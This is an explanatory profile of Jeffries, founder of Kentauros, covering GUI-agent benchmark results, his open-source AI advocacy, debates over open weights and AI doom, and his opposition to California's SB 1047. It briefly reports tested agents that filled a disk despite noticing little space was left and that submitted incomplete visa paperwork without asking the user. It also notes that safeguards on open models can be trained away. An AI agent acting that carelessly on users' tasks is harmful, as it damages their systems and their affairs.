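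Pop-ups still cause trouble. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an advert on a travel-booking site keeps moving around the screen. The agent aims correctly at the close button, but the button has moved by the time it clicks, so a grid would not have helped.

Jeffries was right about compounding errors. OSWorld 2.0 broke down some models' results by task length, and none of those models completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, though they often got partway. An agent that takes 300 steps and cannot recover from a mistake must get each step right about 99.8% of the time to finish half its tasks. Agents therefore need to recover from mistakes, but the tested agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. They also forgot details they had read earlier and missed messages that changed the task. Jeffries had proposed a critic and a better memory for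 much the same problems.

The agents also still lacked common sense at times. One noticed that its computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio files anyway and filled the disk. Others submitted incomplete visa paperwork instead of asking the user for the missing documents. These tests used models from the first half of 2026, and the later scores suggest that such failures have become less common.

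His division of labour is still used, mainly in cheaper systems. Microsoft's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* pairs one model that plans and delegates with a small one that operates the computer. His advice to small teams also has some support. Simular, a smaller company that helped create OSWorld 2.0, built an agent that combines learned models with explicit rules. It completed 28.25% of the benchmark's tasks at $15.70 each, beating the best result from June at less than a quarter of the cost, though Simular had the advantage of building its agent later.

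### What the company does now

Kentauros seems to have moved away from general GUI agents. AgentSea's GitHub page has 45 repositories and features Robbie G2 but no later version, so it is unclear whether the company ever released G3. Two of the other featured projects, OSUniverse and r1-computer-use, continue the earlier work. OSUniverse is a test for GUI agents, and r1-computer-use applies ideas from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, to operating a computer. The software directory MeshKore (2026) lists SurfKit's last activity as 26 June 2025.

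Another featured project, Flashbacker, adds memory between sessions and a set of AI personas to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team improved another company's agent instead of building its own, which fits Jeffries's advice to leave general intelligence to the big laboratories.

The entry *kentauros.ai* in an online directory of AI tools describes the product as a way to build and connect "engineering and PE diligence agents". PE most likely stands for private equity, whose firms investigate a company's finances, contracts and technology before buying it. That market would be much narrower than the one for a general assistant for any computer. But the company had not claimed the entry, which lists no customers and no author for the description.

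Jeffries's own position is also unclear. An undated contributor page at Freethink, an online magazine, still lists him as chief executive of Kentauros, but his biography on X in mid-2026 did not mention the company.

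## What does he argue in Future History?

Future History is Jeffries's newsletter about technology, history and what he calls "the meaning of life". In it, he argues that widely shared intelligence makes life better, and that people who try to hold technology back usually do more harm than they prevent.

Reletter's June 2026 directory entry for *Future History* lists 149 issues over four years, so Jeffries began the newsletter around 2022, the year he worked at Stability AI. That averages about three issues a month, but he had slowed down a lot by then. His five latest essays went back about a year, and the last came out around January 2026.

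One of the five, "If We Build It, Everyone Lives", reverses the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of AI doom. In another, "AI Writes 100% of My Code and 0% of My Code", he reports that almost every senior engineer he knows now writes very little code, which he says wasn't true six months before. Less than a year earlier, he told podcast listeners why he thought agents were stupid.

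### The cost of saying no

Jeffries has also written five articles for Freethink. At least two belong to the series Clear Windows, which Freethink presents as an alternative to the "dark and dystopian technophobia" of the television drama *Black Mirror*. The magazine says he never avoids discussing technology's realistic downsides.

He spends little time on them in *A memo from the future*, his picture of life in 2069. People who take a pill for cancer are back at work the next day, and a robot learns to wash the dishes by downloading an update. He credits such progress to openness to foreigners, trade and new ideas, and offers Athens, Rome and Song-dynasty China as precedents. In *No, AI won't take all the jobs. Here's why*, he argues that the practical difficulties of putting AI to work will prevent total automation. *AI Can Only Steal Your Job If You Tell It How* (2025), a blog post on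 retraining workers, cites that article and dates it 12 September 2025.

Jeffries makes his fullest case against caution in *Technophobia has a body count*, apparently a version of a newsletter essay with the same opening. It is about opportunity cost, the good that people miss when a technology arrives late or never. Opponents of genetically modified crops delayed Golden Rice, which scientists designed to prevent a vitamin deficiency that blinds half a million children a year. President George W. Bush restricted federal money for embryonic stem cell research from 2001, and a paper Jeffries cites estimates that this delayed the first treatments for diabetes and a common eye disease by at least five years.

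His main example is nuclear power. He writes that American reactors had prevented 1.8 million early deaths, citing a 2013 study by researchers at NASA and Columbia University, but that figure is for nuclear power worldwide. His estimate that two or three times as many American reactors would have saved another two to four million people is therefore much too high, though coal does kill far more people than nuclear power.

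Jeffries's choice of examples is a bigger problem. He picks technologies that worked, or that he expects to work, and then counts what people lost by waiting. He leaves out thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. The United States largely escaped because a government reviewer held up the drug's approval. Yglesias (2026) writes in *Technological progress isn't always good* that the Luddites were wrong, but that this isn't a universal law.

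### The comparison with Linux

Jeffries made his main case for open AI in "It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again", the essay in which he recalls pitching Linux to sceptical Unix administrators. It probably dates from November 2023, because he mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator OpenAI released that autumn, and a commenter links to OpenAI's 17 November announcement that its chief executive was leaving.

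Jeffries starts from the success of open source, which he says is the basis of 90% of the world's software. He gives no clear source for that figure, which evidently includes closed products with open parts, since he counts the iPhone. But his general point is sound. A school or a two-person startup can use the same operating system as a government without asking permission, and he expects open-source AI to spread the same way.

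One reader asked in a comment under the essay how far the comparison holds. Few developers of "open" models publish their training code and data along with the weights. The reader likened a model released without that code and data to a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) released without its own source code. People can use it for whatever they like but can't rebuild it from scratch. The reader also pointed out that Meta's Llama models have open weights but not an open source licence, and asked which of the two Jeffries was defending.

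No reply from Jeffries appears there. In the essay he objects to companies withholding "the weights and the datasets and the papers", which suggests he wants them to release all three. But he titled a later essay "Open Weights, Open Society, Open Future", and open weights alone would not give users what Linux gave them.

Cost is another difference. Linux runs on an old desktop computer. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out that AI models need computing power, further training and oversight that only a few organisations can supply. They want publicly funded infrastructure alongside open source. Without something like it, a small school may be free to download a powerful model but unable to run it.

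### Do more eyes make a model safer?

Jeffries argues that open software is more secure because more people look for its flaws. His best evidence comes from cryptography. Governments protect secrets with published algorithms because mathematicians all over the world have tried to break them and failed. Secret algorithms get less testing, and attackers tend to work them out anyway.

The record of ordinary software is more mixed. In 2024 someone hid a back door in XZ, an open-source compression tool used across Linux, after spending years gaining trust within the project. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, cites its discovery as a success for open source in *Why I build open language models* (Interconnects, 2024). It was a narrow success. A Microsoft engineer found the back door because he noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long.

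Weights are also harder to inspect than code. A programmer can read a faulty line and correct it, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Researchers instead have to probe the model from outside or study its internal activity. Having the weights helps with both, so Jeffries has a good point when he says open models are useful for interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers.

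The comparison is weakest for repairs. When Linux developers fix a security hole, most users want the fix and install it. A developer who finds that a published model can help with a cyberattack can release a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it, and they can also train away the safeguards. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note in *Can open weight models ever be safe* that users can adapt open weights to almost any purpose, from customer service to automated hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *AI #37*, an issue of his AI newsletter, that testers must examine every cheap modification of an open model as well as the original, because the developer is in effect releasing them all.

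### Who should hold the weights?

The alternative is for companies to keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet. Jeffries doesn't trust companies to do this. He cites Equifax, the American credit agency, which let hackers take the personal data of about half the country and stayed in business. He adds that even a trustworthy institution may not stay that way, because its people retire, quit or get fired.

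The Equifax case doesn't support publishing weights, though. Nobody responded to that breach by suggesting that credit agencies put everyone's files online. Publishing a dangerous model because thieves might steal it guarantees that they get it, along with everyone else. The risk of theft is a reason to improve security or not to build the model.

His worry about power is more persuasive, though others have put it more carefully. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that strict licensing of AI models would probably concentrate power in a few hands without making people safer. He also admits, as Jeffries rarely does, that the balance between protecting society and letting it protect itself is delicate. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that open weights are the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user, but that they also make it impossible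 to keep the AI from criminals.

How much open models add to crime is a separate question. Lambert wrote in 2024 that researchers had disproved many of the feared risks, including disinformation and phishing. The paper he links to claims only that existing studies had not established how much open models add to the danger from tools people already have. Models have also become far more capable since then.

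### Learning from real use

Jeffries also argues that developers can't find a system's faults in private. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, users immediately got round its rules and posted its mistakes online. He describes them as a free testing team whose work helped OpenAI improve the model.

He supports this with a Fortune article about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI had mainly feared that people would use the model for political disinformation, but the most common abuse was advertising spam. The company also had not foreseen that people would want the model to write computer programs.

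The spam finding no longer holds up well as evidence about disinformation. OpenAI has since banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns, as The Record (October 2026) reported in "OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT". OpenAI says the Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and that some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranians' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little notice. Spam may still be more common, but the original fear of disinformation was reasonable, if early.

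Both of Jeffries's examples also involve closed models. OpenAI could learn from its users because they ran the models on its servers, where it could see what they did, change the model for everyone and ban the worst offenders. The developer of a downloaded model can't do any of this. Outsiders can report problems, and some will publish improvements, but the argument supports early release in general more than open weights.

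### AI doom

Jeffries is angriest when he writes about human extinction. He writes that any estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone is "totally made up" because no statistical model or formula produces it. He compares believers to a cult and refuses to use their vocabulary.

He is right about the statistics. No one has data on past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, so the percentages people quote are personal judgements. Some effective altruists share his doubts, although he accuses their movement of joining forces with "AI Doomsday cultists". *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends dismissing long-range forecasts that have low confidence scores. Another post there, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880.

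No formula shows that the risk is low, either. Jeffries needs it to be low, or at least tolerable, because he argues that AI is a risk worth taking. He compares it to driving, saying that Americans have a 1 in 93 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident and get into cars anyway. Self-driving cars could save about a million lives a year if they cut road deaths by three-quarters. That would be a large benefit, but people can redesign a road after a fatal crash, and extinction would leave no survivors to make changes. Drivers also choose most of their risk, whereas one company's decision to publish a model affects people who never agreed to it.

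Jeffries fairly summarizes his opponents' central argument as the idea that intelligence and niceness don't always go together. He then dismisses it without explaining why they would. He says that arguments for doom fall into the Münchhausen trilemma, the philosophical problem that any attempted proof ends in circular reasoning, an endless chain of reasons or an unproved assumption. But the trilemma applies to all beliefs, including the belief that open source makes AI safer, so it can't count against arguments for doom in particular.

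His account of what his opponents want isn't always reliable. He says MIRI's president puts the chance of extinction at 95%, but the words he quotes describe a debate over whether it is "more like 20% or 95%". He also says the president wants to stop all AI research. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had called in Time magazine that March for a drastic but narrower measure, an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, MIRI's Malo Bourgon said he wanted models that could help discover drugs, then asked whether such models should be open source if they might also help someone make a bioweapon.

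Jeffries also claims that the founder of Inflection AI, presumably Mustafa Suleyman, wanted to make advanced open-source AI illegal, but he gives no quotation to support this.

### What regulation would he accept?

Jeffries does support narrow rules for dangerous uses of AI. He thinks makers of self-driving cars, for example, should meet higher standards of interpretability and risk assessment because their cars can kill people. He complained that the EU's AI Act put social media recommendations in the same high-risk category as self-driving cars. The European Parliament's draft did list the largest platforms' recommendation systems as high-risk, but legislators dropped this from the final law.

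In his Freethink article he adds that good regulation requires proof of harm and creates only "minor speed bumps". This approach works for faults that show up early and can be fixed, but less well for a model that nobody can take back, since the proof may come after millions of people have downloaded it.

Jeffries made the same point himself when he attacked SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. In a post on X in May 2024, he called it a "de-facto ban" on advanced open-source AI because developers would have to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which he wrote would be impossible for one that was widely distributed. Supporters of the bill could agree that this is impossible and see it as the reason to be careful before release.

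His reading of the text was partly right. The wording he quoted could have covered copies on other people's computers, and legislators later limited the duty to models that the developer controls. He was less accurate about liability. He concluded that the original developer would be liable for whatever others did with a model, based on a passage under which a capability could count as hazardous even if it appeared only after experts had fine-tuned the model. That passage only defines which capabilities count as hazardous. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* complained at the time that people were misrepresenting what it called "actually a pretty good bill".

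Much of the post is about Dan Hendrycks, whose AI safety group backed the bill. Jeffries found him charming and measured, and noted that Hendrycks thought a sudden leap to superintelligence was unlikely. But he accused Hendrycks of lying about the bill's purpose. His evidence was the bill's wording and Hendrycks's reported belief in an 80% chance of doom, neither of which shows dishonesty.

That September Jeffries signed an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. The letter's website dates it to 2023, evidently by mistake, since the bill did not exist until 2024. The 228 signatories included the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Robin Rombach, a former colleague of Jeffries at Stability AI. They said they favoured "thoughtful regulation" based on evidence. In his own message to the governor, Jeffries warned that California risked becoming like Europe. Newsom vetoed the bill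 later that month.

### Reception

Lambert gave Jeffries his clearest endorsement from a researcher in the field. He complained that most arguments for open-source AI "feel like damage control" and named two writers who had offered a hopeful vision instead: the policy writer Dean Ball, and Jeffries for "Open Weights, Open Society, Open Future". The mention is brief, and Lambert has a stricter standard for openness, wanting models that are "not partially open, but truly open". He also thinks image generators, the kind of model Jeffries used to defend at Stability AI, probably need narrow regulation.

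Otherwise, there is little sign of prominent researchers or policymakers engaging with the newsletter. Reletter shows 10 to 49 apparent likes for each of the five latest essays. That is few for a writer who claims more than five million readers, though most of them presumably found him on Medium.

His position nonetheless has powerful backers. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, the Linux Foundation and others signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights too soon, according to Idah's *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*. Microsoft also signed, though Jeffries's essay recalls that its leaders once called Linux a cancer. The copy of the letter that Microsoft (2026) published contains several of Jeffries's arguments from 2023: outsiders can't see how closed models fail, thieves can breach them, and open-source software has shown that transparency can be safer than secrecy.

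AI company employees published a very different letter that summer, asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Willison, 2026). Jeffries has made no known public comment on either letter.
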